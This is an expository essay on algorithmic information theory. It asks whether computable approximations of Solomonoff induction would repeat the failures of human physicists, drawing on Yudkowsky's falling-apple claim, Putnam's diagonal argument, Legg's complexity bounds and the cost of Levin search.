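# Whether bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction inherit human theorists' failures

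## The question and the ideal reasoner behind it

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical ideal of learning from data, which Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, published in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from, favours short programs over long ones, and combines the predictions of all the programs that fit the data. Its predictions eventually become accurate for any pattern a computer could produce, but no computer can carry out the method itself.

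Writers on the risks of advanced AI have used this ideal to estimate what a superintelligence, a machine that reasons far better than any human, might work out from very little evidence. But real machines have finite time and memory, so they cannot consider every hypothesis. Human physicists couldn't either, and they confidently held many theories that they later gave up. The question is whether a real superintelligence, which would also have to choose which hypotheses to consider, would fail in the same ways.

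### The third frame of a falling apple

One much-discussed estimate of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* (2008). The stars start to flicker, one per second, and a civilisation with many people as intelligent as Einstein reads the flickers as binary data. One frame of the message has 4,194,304 bits, and ten years pass before the next. By then the physicists have two leading theories. One is that the data depict objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that they encode a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The first 128 bits of the new frame rule out the automaton. One team then uses only the first 32 rows of the frame to write equations that seem elegant, and these predict the other 224 rows well.

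Yudkowsky argues that humans, including Einstein, use only a tiny part of the information that reaches their senses. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence, which revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, would do far better. In his example, it watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, it would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of spacetime, "under direct consideration", though perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics. He adds that it might even guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

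Yudkowsky based this on the simplicity of physical law and on the fact that Riemann had worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. He agreed with critics that finite data can support only so much deduction, but he put the limit very high. Each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and Solomonoff induction is the upper limit on what can be deduced. He illustrated this limit by asking readers to imagine using infinite computing power to simulate every universe with simple physics and find those in which the observed data appear.

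The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023) disputed this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal granted that a superintelligence could decode the images, notice that patches of red pixels move together, and infer solid objects in three dimensions. With three frames, it could also form theories of acceleration. But the frames fit many hypotheses simpler than Newton's theory, let alone Einstein's. For example, the camera might be in a spaceship that accelerates at a constant rate, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything, whereas Newtonian gravity needs an off-screen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

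Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton, since they don't visibly approach each other. But by titotal's figures, the pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about $2 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. The acceleration titotal derives from this force is roughly ten times too small, but the corrected figure still moves each apple only about a nanometre in ten seconds. The observations that favoured general relativity over Newton's theory were a slow drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the sun, neither of which a webcam pointed at an apple records. The essay's illustrations are also a trick, since the apple and grass in them are computer graphics drawn by software that includes neither theory of gravity.

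Yudkowsky and titotal are to some extent answering different questions. Yudkowsky claimed that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses. For titotal, the claim had to be about deduction, with a high probability for Newtonian gravity and a decent one for general relativity, because a monkey at a typewriter can produce the equations without deducing anything. The ideal reasoner has every computable theory on its list before the first frame arrives, and frames can only move a theory up or down. Here titotal's objection holds however much computing power the reasoner has, because the reasoner lacks data that would separate hypotheses predicting the same frames.

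A different gap matters more for the risks of AI. Yudkowsky made a claim about a superintelligence but supported it with facts about a reasoner that has infinite computing power. He saw this gap. He wrote that he would like to say that even a Bayesian superintelligence will not come close to using its senses efficiently, but that he did not trust his ability to set such limits. He added that he would still bet on this limit at moderate odds.

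Readers raised the same issue when they commented on *That Alien Message* in 2008. Pearson proposed showing the bent grass to AIXItl, which makes an ideal agent based on Solomonoff induction computable by capping program length and running time, and did not expect it to derive modern physics. Marcello agreed that one could in principle try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the best, but said that nobody has the computing power to do so. Marcello added that intelligent reasoners can find shortcuts through searches that look impossible. Much of the disagreement about bounded reasoners is about how to weigh those two points.

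The apple is also a strange test case because it pairs unlimited computation with almost no data. A machine that somebody could build would have a great deal of data but limited computation, and titotal conceded that no real system would have anywhere near as few observations as the one in the thought experiment.

### Programs as hypotheses

The ideal reasoner receives its data as a string of bits, such as a webcam frame. Its hypotheses are programs, also strings of bits, that run on a fixed universal computer, a machine that can run any program. It considers every program whose output begins with the data so far. A program of $L$ bits has weight $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit of length halves the weight. When a new bit of data arrives, the reasoner permanently rules out every program that printed something else. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight that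 belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

The total weight behind a data string $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-L(p)}$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that program $p$, run on the universal computer $U$, prints something that begins with $x$. The sum covers only programs without surplus bits at the end, so that no program enters twice with padding. This weighting over data strings is the universal prior, and the probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)$ divided by $M(x)$.

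For example, suppose the data so far are 01010101, and exactly two programs on the chosen computer fit them. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 four times, then only 1s. (The lengths are made up for the example.) Their weights are $2^{-10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and $2^{-20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. The method therefore gives a probability of 1,024/1,025, about 99.9 per cent, to the next bit being 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the short program is ruled out and the long one gets all the probability, despite its much lower starting weight.

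*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) derives the rule of halving the weight with every bit from an assumption that looks neutral about simplicity. The assumption is that all bit strings of some large length are equally probable, with each string read as a program. If the length is 30 bits, $2^{20}$ strings begin with the 10-bit program and $2^{10}$ begin with the 20-bit program. Bits after a complete program don't affect what it prints, so the ratio of the two weights is again 1,024 to 1. Equivalently, $2^{-L}$ is the chance of typing an $L$-bit program by flipping a coin for each bit.

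Running time does not affect a program's weight. A 10-bit program that needs a billion years to print its next bit gets more weight than a 20-bit program that prints it at once. Each program is deterministic, but a mixture of programs that disagree about the next bit gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1. With the right mixture, the method can represent any random process whose probabilities a computer could calculate.

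In the dispute about the apple, suppose one program prints the frames by giving the apple a constant downward acceleration, and another prints them from general relativity. Both must also describe the apple, the light and the camera, because they print pixels. If the relativistic program is 20 bits longer, it starts at odds of about a million to one against, and the odds stay there as long as the two programs print identical frames. (The section on cost discusses how long a program for real physics would have to be.) General relativity is "under consideration" in the sense that its weight is above zero, as is the spaceship's.

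### What the ideal guarantees, and why no computer can run it

The case for treating this as an ideal rests on a theorem. Suppose that some program prints the entire infinite sequence of data, and that the shortest such program has $K$ bits. At each step the method gives the bit that actually comes next some probability, and the remainder is probability that it wasted on the wrong bit. Add up the waste over all steps, for ever, and the sum is finite:

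$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\;\le\;K\ln 2$$

Here $x_t$ is the bit at step $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is all the bits before it. Because the infinite sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the probability of the correct bit tends to 1. For a sequence with a 10-bit program, the sum cannot exceed about 6.9, so the method can give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 13 times in the whole sequence.

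The proof is short. The true program never contradicts the data, so the surviving weight never falls below $2^{-K}$. That weight starts at 1 or less, and each time the method gives probability $q$ to the bit that occurs, the weight is multiplied by $q$. The product of all the $q$s is therefore at least $2^{-K}$. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of $-\ln q$ over all steps is at most $K \ln 2$. Since $1-q$ is never larger than $-\ln q$, the bound follows. Solomonoff proved a related result in 1978 for data with a random element, provided that the probabilities are computable.

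Little of this depends on simplicity. The proof needs the true program to have a weight above zero, and the size of that weight only affects how long the errors can go on. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) makes this point against people who think the theorem vindicates Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple theories. In his view, the method is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, and it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds.

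The guarantee has limits that bear on the comparison with human science. It assumes that a computable process generates the data, an assumption Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. It limits the total error but not when errors occur, so the method can still mispredict when a source that has followed a simple pattern for a century changes. The choice of universal computer also matters when data are scarce. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for a short string one can always pick a computer that makes any given continuation the most probable, although the influence of this choice fades as the data grow. Finally, the theorem concerns predictions, so no amount of data will distinguish between two programs that describe the world quite differently but print the same bits forever.

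The obstacle to running the method is the halting problem. To add up the programs' weights, one has to know which programs print the data. A program may print the first few bits correctly and then stop printing, either because it is still computing the next bit or because it is stuck in an endless loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish, and the same difficulty applies to whether a program will ever print another bit. A computer can still run all programs in rotation, a few steps each, and add a program's weight to the total whenever it reproduces the data. The total gradually rises towards $M(x)$, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go, because a short program, which carries more weight, may still be running and may yet print the data. Predictions are harder to approximate because each is a ratio of two such totals.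 Sterkenburg explains that the best available estimates of this ratio eventually converge, but a later estimate isn't guaranteed to improve on an earlier one. Solomonoff induction is therefore incomputable, meaning that no algorithm is sure to finish with the right answer. A diagonal argument due to the philosopher Hilary Putnam also rules out any computable predictor with the same guarantee as Solomonoff induction.

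### The argument from boundedness

So no superintelligence will be a Solomonoff inductor. The argument from boundedness starts from that fact and ends with the prediction that real superintelligent systems will fail in ways similar to how human theorists failed. It needs four premises.

1. Every real reasoner, human or machine, only approximates the ideal.
2. Every feasible approximation must search selectively, examining some hypotheses and leaving most of them unexamined.
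3. Human theories failed because human search was selective.
4. The likeness between human search and machine search is close enough for the human record to inform expectations about superintelligent systems.

If "approximates" in premise 1 only means "falls short of", the premise follows from incomputability and nobody needs to dispute it. But the word often seems to mean that real reasoners have made some progress towards the ideal, and that we can ask how much. Sterkenburg denies that this second reading has much content, because for any computable predictor one can choose a universal computer on which the predictor counts as an approximation.

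Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1, although people treat it as if it does. A machine could run every program up to a certain length for a certain number of steps and tally their predictions. That procedure is finite, requires no judgement about which hypotheses look promising, and is an approximation by any definition. It is impractical because running that many programs takes too much computation. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the situation to chess, where a program could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of moves to the end of every possible game. There are more possible games than atoms in the universe, so chess programs search small trees and use heuristics to decide which branches to cut. This is heuristic search, which examines only some candidates, using rules that often help but do not guarantee finding the best one.

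The chess example supports the argument but also raises a difficulty for it. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that searched in this selective way, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov while leaving nearly all of the tree unexamined. A reasoner that must search selectively can miss things, but we can infer very little from this about how often it will, or whether it will miss what a human would.

Premise 3 moves the argument from mathematics to history, with a claim about what caused theories to fail. Some theories fail for lack of data. Someone who had seen only titotal's frames and settled on a constant downward acceleration would be wrong about gravity even after a flawless search of every hypothesis. The automaton theory in Yudkowsky's story is a similar case, since it failed when new data arrived. Premise 3 needs failures caused by limited computation. In these cases the available data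 already favoured a better theory, but nobody had thought of it, or nobody could do the calculations that would have exposed the difference. Habits peculiar to humans, such as loyalty to a teacher's theory or a taste for certain shapes, can also keep people from considering a hypothesis when doing so would have taken almost no computation. Evidence for premise 3 therefore has to consist of cases in which limited search caused the failure, and a list of abandoned theories does not show which cases those are.

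Even if all of that is right, the argument still depends heavily on premise 4. Two reasoners can both search selectively and overlook different things. If the theories that physicists missed lay only slightly beyond their reach, a system that examined a million times as many hypotheses would find them while still searching selectively. Its own blind spots would then be ones that do not appear in the history of physics. But a system that learned from human writing which hypotheses are worth considering might inherit human blind spots along with human skill.

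## What it means to approximate an incomputable method

According to Premise 1 of the argument from boundedness, every real reasoner only approximates the ideal. An approximation of an ordinary quantity has a known margin of error. Using 3.14 for pi, for example, gives an error of less than 0.002, and a computer can make the error as small as anyone likes. Nobody can approximate Solomonoff induction to within a chosen margin of error, so the meaning of "approximation" there depends on which part of the method one tries to compute.

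### Three grades of computability

A quantity is computable if some algorithm, given any margin of error, eventually stops with an answer within that margin. Pi, for example, is computable.

A quantity is semi-computable if some algorithm produces an endless list of estimates that never go down and that converge to the true value. Each estimate is therefore a lower bound, but the user doesn't know how far below the true value it is. The universal prior is semi-computable because the total from running all programs in rotation can only rise towards the prior's true value.

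A quantity is limit-computable if an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to its true value. The estimates may rise and fall along the way, so none of them is a guaranteed lower bound. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe such a procedure as an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a provisional answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the algorithm has run long enough, but the user doesn't know how long that is. Leike and Hutter prove that the predictions of Solomonoff induction are limit-computable but not semi-computable.

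The reason is that a prediction is a ratio of two rising totals, and such a ratio can move either way. Suppose the data are 01010101 again, and this time three programs fit them:

- a fast 20-bit program that prints 01 four times and then only 1s
- a slower 10-bit program that prints 01 forever
- a 9-bit program, slower still, whose ninth bit of output is a 1.

If the user stops when only the 20-bit program has printed nine bits, the estimated probability of a 1 is 100 per cent. Once the 10-bit program has also printed nine bits, the estimate drops to 1/1,025, or about 0.1 per cent. When the 9-bit program has done so too, it rises to 2,049/3,073, or about two thirds. A user who stopped at the second stage would have been almost certain of a 0, and could not have told from the computation that a program with more weight was still running.

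Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm, however clever, can approach Solomonoff induction's predictions from below, with estimates that only rise toward the true values. If one could, then whenever its estimate for "the next bit is a 1" passed one half, the true probability would be above one half too. One could then feed the method 1s until the estimate passes one half, insert a 0, and repeat this forever. The estimate always passes one half eventually, because an unbroken run of 1s is a computable pattern and Solomonoff induction learns all of those. But the sequence with the inserted 0s is also computable, since this procedure generates it. The method would give each of the infinitely many inserted 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts the guarantee that it learns every computable sequence.

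Some versions of the ideal can't be approximated even in the limit. The universal prior includes programs that reproduce the data and then never print another bit, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them, which keeps them limit-computable, meaning that some ordinary computation converges to them. One could instead leave out every program that ever stops printing, but Leike and Hutter prove that on some universal computers the resulting prior is not limit-computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI, the ideal agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions, is not limit-computable either, although an agent whose choices come within a fixed margin of the best is.

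Premise 1 is therefore weaker than it sounds. A computation can converge to the ideal predictions, but we can never tell from it how close it has come, and no computation converges to the exactly optimal agent.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Any predictor that somebody could build is computable. In 1963 Putnam published an argument that every such predictor fails on some computable pattern. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2019) reconstructs the argument as showing that no method can meet two demands at once. The first is that the method should eventually learn any computable pattern, so that the probability it gives to the pattern's next instance rises above one half and stays there. The second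 is that the method should itself be computable.

The proof gives a procedure for building a sequence that defeats a given predictor. Each step runs the predictor on the bits so far and adds the bit with the lower predicted probability, or a 0 if the two are equally probable.

Take a very simple predictor, the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. After $n$ bits, of which $k$ were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. The recipe then produces these bits:

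| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit that the recipe adds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

Laplace's rule predicts the next bit from the number of 0s and 1s so far, regardless of their order. If the sequence is 010101 and so on forever, the rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. It therefore does no better than a coin flip, even though a child could easily see the pattern.

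Adding the missing hypothesis repairs the rule. The new predictor starts with half its probability on "0 and 1 alternate forever, starting with 0" and half on Laplace's rule, and it learns 010101… almost at once. But the recipe also works against this predictor. Suppose it starts with a 0 again, since the first bit can be arbitrary. The predictor then gives a probability of 7/9 to a 1, so the recipe adds a 0. This rules out the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, and the recipe goes on to add 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The repaired predictor never learns the resulting sequence, 0011010101…, and if that sequence is added to its hypotheses too, the recipe will produce another that it never learns.

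For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it fails to predict by repeatedly adding a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because we can generate it using the predictor's program. The probability of the sequence so far at least halves with every bit, so the infinite sequence gets a probability of zero. Solomonoff induction avoids this failure only because it is incomputable, so no program can run it to find out which bit to add.

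Putnam thought that science also escapes the diagonal argument, since scientists propose theories and don't simply extrapolate from data. He described a method that takes hypotheses in the order in which people propose them and always uses the first one that has fitted all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. But Sterkenburg argues that the method isn't fully specified until one says where the proposals come from, and that a computable source of proposals is open to the same diagonal argument. Putnam's guarantee also depends on someone proposing the true hypothesis, and how often scientists failed to propose the right theory when they had the evidence for it is a question for the history of physics.

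One of Putnam's example patterns was a row of objects that are red at exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, so a logic of induction needn't be able to learn it. He would admit only laws in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of the outcomes just before it. Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish the prime-number law. Carnap was in effect choosing an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. Putnam's theorem implies that every computable learner has such a bias, but it doesn't determine which one. Carnap chose his by asking what human physicists would find worth considering.

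### Two approximations that never agree

If every approximation leaves something out, different approximations may disagree. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that we can't count on more data to bring them into agreement.

A common objection to Solomonoff induction is that its universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. Defenders reply that the choice stops mattering in the long run, because all versions of the prior almost surely converge on the same predictions. Another common objection is that no computer can run the method. Defenders reply that computable approximations exist. Neth grants both replies for the sake of argument, but denies that anyone can use them together.

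The convergence theorem guarantees convergence between two priors only if they assign probability zero to the same events. All versions of the universal prior meet this condition, but computable approximations may not, because each assigns probability zero to its own diagonal sequence and another may assign that sequence a positive probability.

Laplace's rule and its repaired version are a simple pair of this kind. After 100 bits of the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule gives a probability of exactly one half to the next bit being 0, while the repaired predictor gives it a probability within one part in $10^{30}$ of 1. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the alternation continuing forever, and the repaired predictor gives it almost 1. More bits of the same sequence only increase their disagreement. Neth relies on a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart (2018) that covers such cases. If two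 priors disagree about what has zero probability, then at least one of them gives positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

Approximations can diverge in this way because people start from different universal computers, or because they start from the same one and cut the computation short in different ways. Agreeing on a computer therefore wouldn't be enough to prevent the divergence. People could also require all acceptable approximations to give zero probability to the same things, but then every approximation would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff induction was meant to exclude none of them.

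A defender can also say that the approximation is only a calculating tool, and that the agent's real probabilities are the ideal ones. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if an agent could have such probabilities. He doubts that it could, since it seems plausible that a physical agent can only represent and act on a computable prior, though he doesn't claim to have proved this.

The result shows that two machines could be bounded, consistent and equally well informed, and still make different mistakes from each other, let alone from humans. This counts against the idea that limited computation leads all reasoners to the same mistakes. It doesn't show that any two systems in use today will disagree forever about real data, and they will agree on patterns that both can learn.

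### How complex a predictor has to be

Each repair to Laplace's rule made its program longer. Legg (2006) proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this added length is unavoidable. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. Putnam's recipe adds only a short instruction to the predictor's program, so the sequence that defeats a predictor is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must therefore have a complexity of about $n$ bits or more, even if it has unlimited time and data. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it was supposed to learn.

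Some complex sequences are easy to learn, however. A predictor that always predicts 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed only by 0s, since it makes many mistakes at first and then none. Legg's limit applies to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity.

Predictors close to the limit do exist, and Legg describes one. Its program contains a single number, $h$, which counts the programs of up to $n$ bits that go on printing forever. To predict the next bit after $k$ bits of data, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits, then follows one whose output matches the data. Once $k$ is large enough, every program that will ever stop printing does so before reaching $k+1$ bits, so the predictor never waits for a program that has nothing more to print. Knowing $h$ avoids the halting problem, which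 would normally make it impossible to tell when to stop waiting. But no algorithm can compute $h$ for every $n$, because it would then give a short predictor for every level of complexity, which Legg's theorem rules out.

Even if mathematicians had a very general predictor, they might be unable to prove that it was one. Legg shows that any given consistent system of axioms has a complexity limit, and that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular program learns everything up to a level beyond that limit. He puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system, and concludes that work on very general predictors must at some stage become mainly experimental.

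A further theorem of Legg's removes much of the support that these results seem to give the argument from boundedness. The sequences that require complex predictors are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose $n$th bit takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to produce, at least from some point on. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each. That limit of $2^n$ steps is extremely generous, and if a physical process can be simulated anywhere near that fast, incomputability alone doesn't stop a machine from learning to predict it. The machine would need enough time, however, and predicting what follows the 50th bit would already take about $2^{102}$ steps, or $5 \times 10^{30}$.

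A predictor fast enough to run in practice misses at least one pattern that is nearly as fast to produce. Generating that pattern takes little more work per bit than running the predictor and flipping its answer. Laplace's rule, for example, needs almost no computation, and neither does 010101…, the sequence that defeats it. Legg notes that the theorem about complexity also holds for measures that count computing time, for the same reason. For a real superintelligence, then, limited computing time is a far more serious constraint than incomputability, and it provides most of the support for premise 1.

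### The gold standard and the stopping rule

Solomonoff knew that his method was incomputable, but he wrote in 1997 that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for systems that learn from data. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this view by pointing to other ideals that people can't carry out in full. They mention perfect chess and quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and charged matter interact, which in principle covers all of chemistry. Its calculations are infeasible for almost any real molecule, so chemists use simpler methods that can count as approximations to it, with great success. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that in practice it hardly matters whether the exact answer is impossible to compute or would merely take far too much computation, because either way one has to look for a good approximation.

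On a fixed universal computer, raising the limits on program length and running time brings in more programs, and letting the limits grow without end recovers Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that this gives a clear sense in which higher limits make a better approximation.

But perfect play in chess can be computed in a finite number of steps, and in an endgame simple enough for a computer to search completely, one can check a program's moves against it. No such check is possible for Solomonoff induction, because it is incomputable. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that useful approximations may be more likely for problems that are infeasible but computable, and that the existing approximations to Solomonoff induction are infeasible, crude or limited.

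Sterkenburg raises a more basic objection. Anyone who uses a limit-computable method has to stop the computation and issue a prediction. If a computer can follow the rule for when to stop, the method and the rule together make a computable predictor, and Putnam's recipe constructs a computable pattern that it fails to learn. If no computer can follow the rule, the ideal was never achievable in practice. The ideal was special because it learns every computable pattern, and every approximation loses that property completely, however long it runs before it stops.

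A defender could fairly answer that Deep Blue also gave up the guarantee of perfect play and still beat Kasparov, so a predictor without a universal guarantee needn't be a bad one. However, Deep Blue's strength depended on how well its heuristics suited chess, and the rules for perfect play didn't supply those heuristics. Sterkenburg similarly complains that designers can't use the gold standard to predict which of two approximations will do better on the data they are likely to meet. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and that designers would do better to study the inductive bias their method is bound to have.

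Context tree weighting, one of the approximations that Rathmanner and Hutter favour, illustrates such a bias. It is a data compression method that predicts each bit from the few bits before it. Its hypotheses are trees, each of which specifies how far to look back and what to predict in each case. The number of trees grows doubly exponentially with the maximum depth, but a computer can average over all of them exactly with little computation, giving simpler trees more weight. The method therefore considers every hypothesis in its class instead of searching selectively, though it still has blind spots because it can't learn anything outside that class. This matters for premise 2, which holds that selective search is the only feasible option, because a designer can also choose a narrow class of hypotheses and cover it completely.

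With a fixed maximum depth, the method satisfies Carnap's restriction on which laws to consider. It therefore can't learn Putnam's prime-number law. Its trees can't express the law, because no fixed stretch of earlier bits is enough to tell whether the next position is prime. Carnap's physicists would also miss the law, but because they would think it too silly to test. Laplace's rule, by contrast, misses a pattern that any physicist would notice.

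Putnam's recipe constructs each blind spot from the predictor's own program. If human reasoning is computable, human science must have such a blind spot too, but a machine that runs a different program may not share it. Limited computation alone would not make a machine share our blind spots. It could share them if, for example, its designers followed Carnap and left out the hypotheses that human physicists find absurd.

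## The cost of trying every hypothesis

A machine that tried every hypothesis would not need heuristics to choose among them, so premise 2 would be false if such a machine were practical. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a way to organise such a search, and its running time is easy to calculate.

### Levin search and Hutter search

Levin search runs all programs side by side. A program of $L$ bits gets a share of $2^{-L}$ of the computing time, which is also its weight in Solomonoff induction. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

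1. In phase $i$, the machine runs every program shorter than $i$ bits, and a program of $L$ bits gets $2^{i-L}$ steps.
2. Whenever a program produces an answer, the machine checks it, and stops if the answer is correct.
3. If no answer is correct, the machine starts phase $i+1$, in which every program gets twice as many steps.

A 10-bit program that solves the problem in about a million steps ($2^{20}$) would finish in phase 30, as would a 20-bit program that takes about a thousand steps ($2^{10}$). Phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps because the shares add up to at most 1, so the first 30 phases together take at most about two billion steps. In general, the search takes about $2^L \times t$ steps, plus the time for checking, to find an $L$-bit program that runs for $t$ steps.

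In Levin search, each extra bit of a program's length delays its discovery as much as doubling its running time would. The search will find a fast 20-bit program long before a 10-bit program that takes a billion years, whereas Solomonoff induction gives the shorter one more weight.

The method also needs a quick way to check answers, since most programs produce useless output. When the task is to explain data, the machine can compare each program's output with the data. It can also keep running after it finds the first program that fits, to collect others.

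The factor of $2^L$ makes Levin search expensive. Hutter found an algorithm, now known as Hutter search, that avoids multiplying the running time by this factor if the problem has an exact mathematical specification. It spends 10 per cent of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for proofs that some program always gives the right answer within a stated time. Another 10 per cent goes on calculating those time limits for the input at hand. The remaining 80 per cent goes on running whichever program has the best limit so far. For an input $x$, the total time is at most

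$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

Here $p$ is any program that has such a proof, $t_p(x)$ is its time limit, and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate that limit. The constants $c_p$ and $d_p$ don't depend on $x$. If the limits are quick to calculate, then on large enough inputs Hutter search is at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, even if nobody has found that program yet.

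But the constants still contain an exponential factor, because $c_p$ grows as $2^l$, where $l$ is the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof would fit into 125 characters of text, yet $c_p$ would already exceed $10^{300}$ steps. Hutter admits that his bounds on the constants are "tremendous", and says that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. It therefore applies to finding the shortest program that prints given data within a million steps, but not to finding the theory that will still be right next century. Hutter search also can't exploit a shortcut unless one exists. Whether there is one for finding short programs depends partly on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and are the basis of much of cryptography.

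### How far a budget reaches

As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, was Grok 4's, which took xAI about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. There are about $3 \times 10^{26}$ strings of 88 bits, and every shorter program is the beginning of some of them. That many operations would therefore be enough to run every program of up to about 88 bits for one step.

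In ordinary text, with eight bits to a character, 88 bits is 11 characters. That is just enough for the Python program `print("hi")`.

Developers may have used more computation since then without publishing the figure, but even ten times as much would let enumeration cover programs only a little over three bits longer. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. At that rate, the maximum program length would increase by about 2.3 bits a year.

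One step per program is also far too few. A frame in Yudkowsky's alien message has $2^{22}$ bits, so a program that prints one bit per step needs $2^{22}$ steps to print one. With the same budget, Levin search could find a program no longer than about 66 bits. A machine could save some time by dropping each program at its first wrong bit, but it couldn't drop the ones still computing.

In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated an upper limit on the number of operations that any computer could have performed so far. Under quantum mechanics, the maximum number of operations a system can perform per second is proportional to its energy. Lloyd multiplied this maximum rate for all the matter in the observable universe by the universe's age and got about $10^{120}$ operations. That would be enough to run one step of every program up to about 398 bits long, or some 50 characters.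 The estimate is rough, but an error of a factor of 100 would change this maximum length by less than seven bits.

In online discussions of how much a superintelligence could infer from a video, people have guessed that a program for general relativity would take a few thousand bits, less than a kilobyte, or fewer than 500 lines of Python. These guesses vary widely, since 500 lines at 30 characters per line come to about 120,000 bits. But even at one kilobyte, there are about $10^{2400}$ possible programs, far too many to enumerate.

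The guesses also cover only the laws. One participant who thought the task feasible allowed about a megabyte for everything else a program needs to print a webcam's pixels.

A short program for the laws may also be very slow. The obvious way to simulate quantum particles exactly, even particles with only two states each, doubles the computation with every particle added. In Levin search, simulating 400 such particles would lengthen the search as much as adding 400 bits to the program. A bounded search would therefore tend to find a longer program that computes a good approximation before it found the exact law. This is one way limited computation could lead a machine to a false theory even without any human habits, although the theory would predict well.

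### Richer languages and quantum computers

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language that has the curvature of spacetime as a built-in operation, Einstein's equation is $G = 8\pi T$ in suitable units. If the language has 64 symbols, each symbol takes six bits, so the equation's five symbols take 30 bits. There are about a billion 30-bit strings, and an ordinary laptop could list them all.

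The other bits have gone into the definitions of $G$, $\pi$ and $T$, which somebody had to find first. Einstein didn't have to search for the geometry, because Riemann had already supplied it. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, makes a similar point about his own learning system, which searched for programs in the high-level language Scheme. He writes that "much intelligence is already present" in such a language, and that his system simply uses it.

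Doubling the number of symbols in a language adds one bit to the code for each symbol, so a bigger vocabulary shortens some hypotheses only by lengthening others. A machine that enumerates formulas in the language of human mathematics will soon reach theories that physicists could easily have written down, but may never reach theories that are awkward to express in that language. It could therefore pick up human blind spots from its notation even if it tried every formula its computing resources allowed.

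Quantum computers would speed up the search, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially with program length. The best-known quantum search method finds one item among $N$ in about $\sqrt{N}$ steps, so searching programs of $L$ bits would take about $2^{L/2}$ steps instead of $2^L$. Catt and Hutter (2020), in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, obtained the same quadratic speed-up for calculating the speed prior, an approximation to the universal prior that also penalises slow programs. They also give an exponentially faster algorithm, but its approximation is cruder. They warn that the probabilities are often so small that the error can exceed the result without a great many trials.

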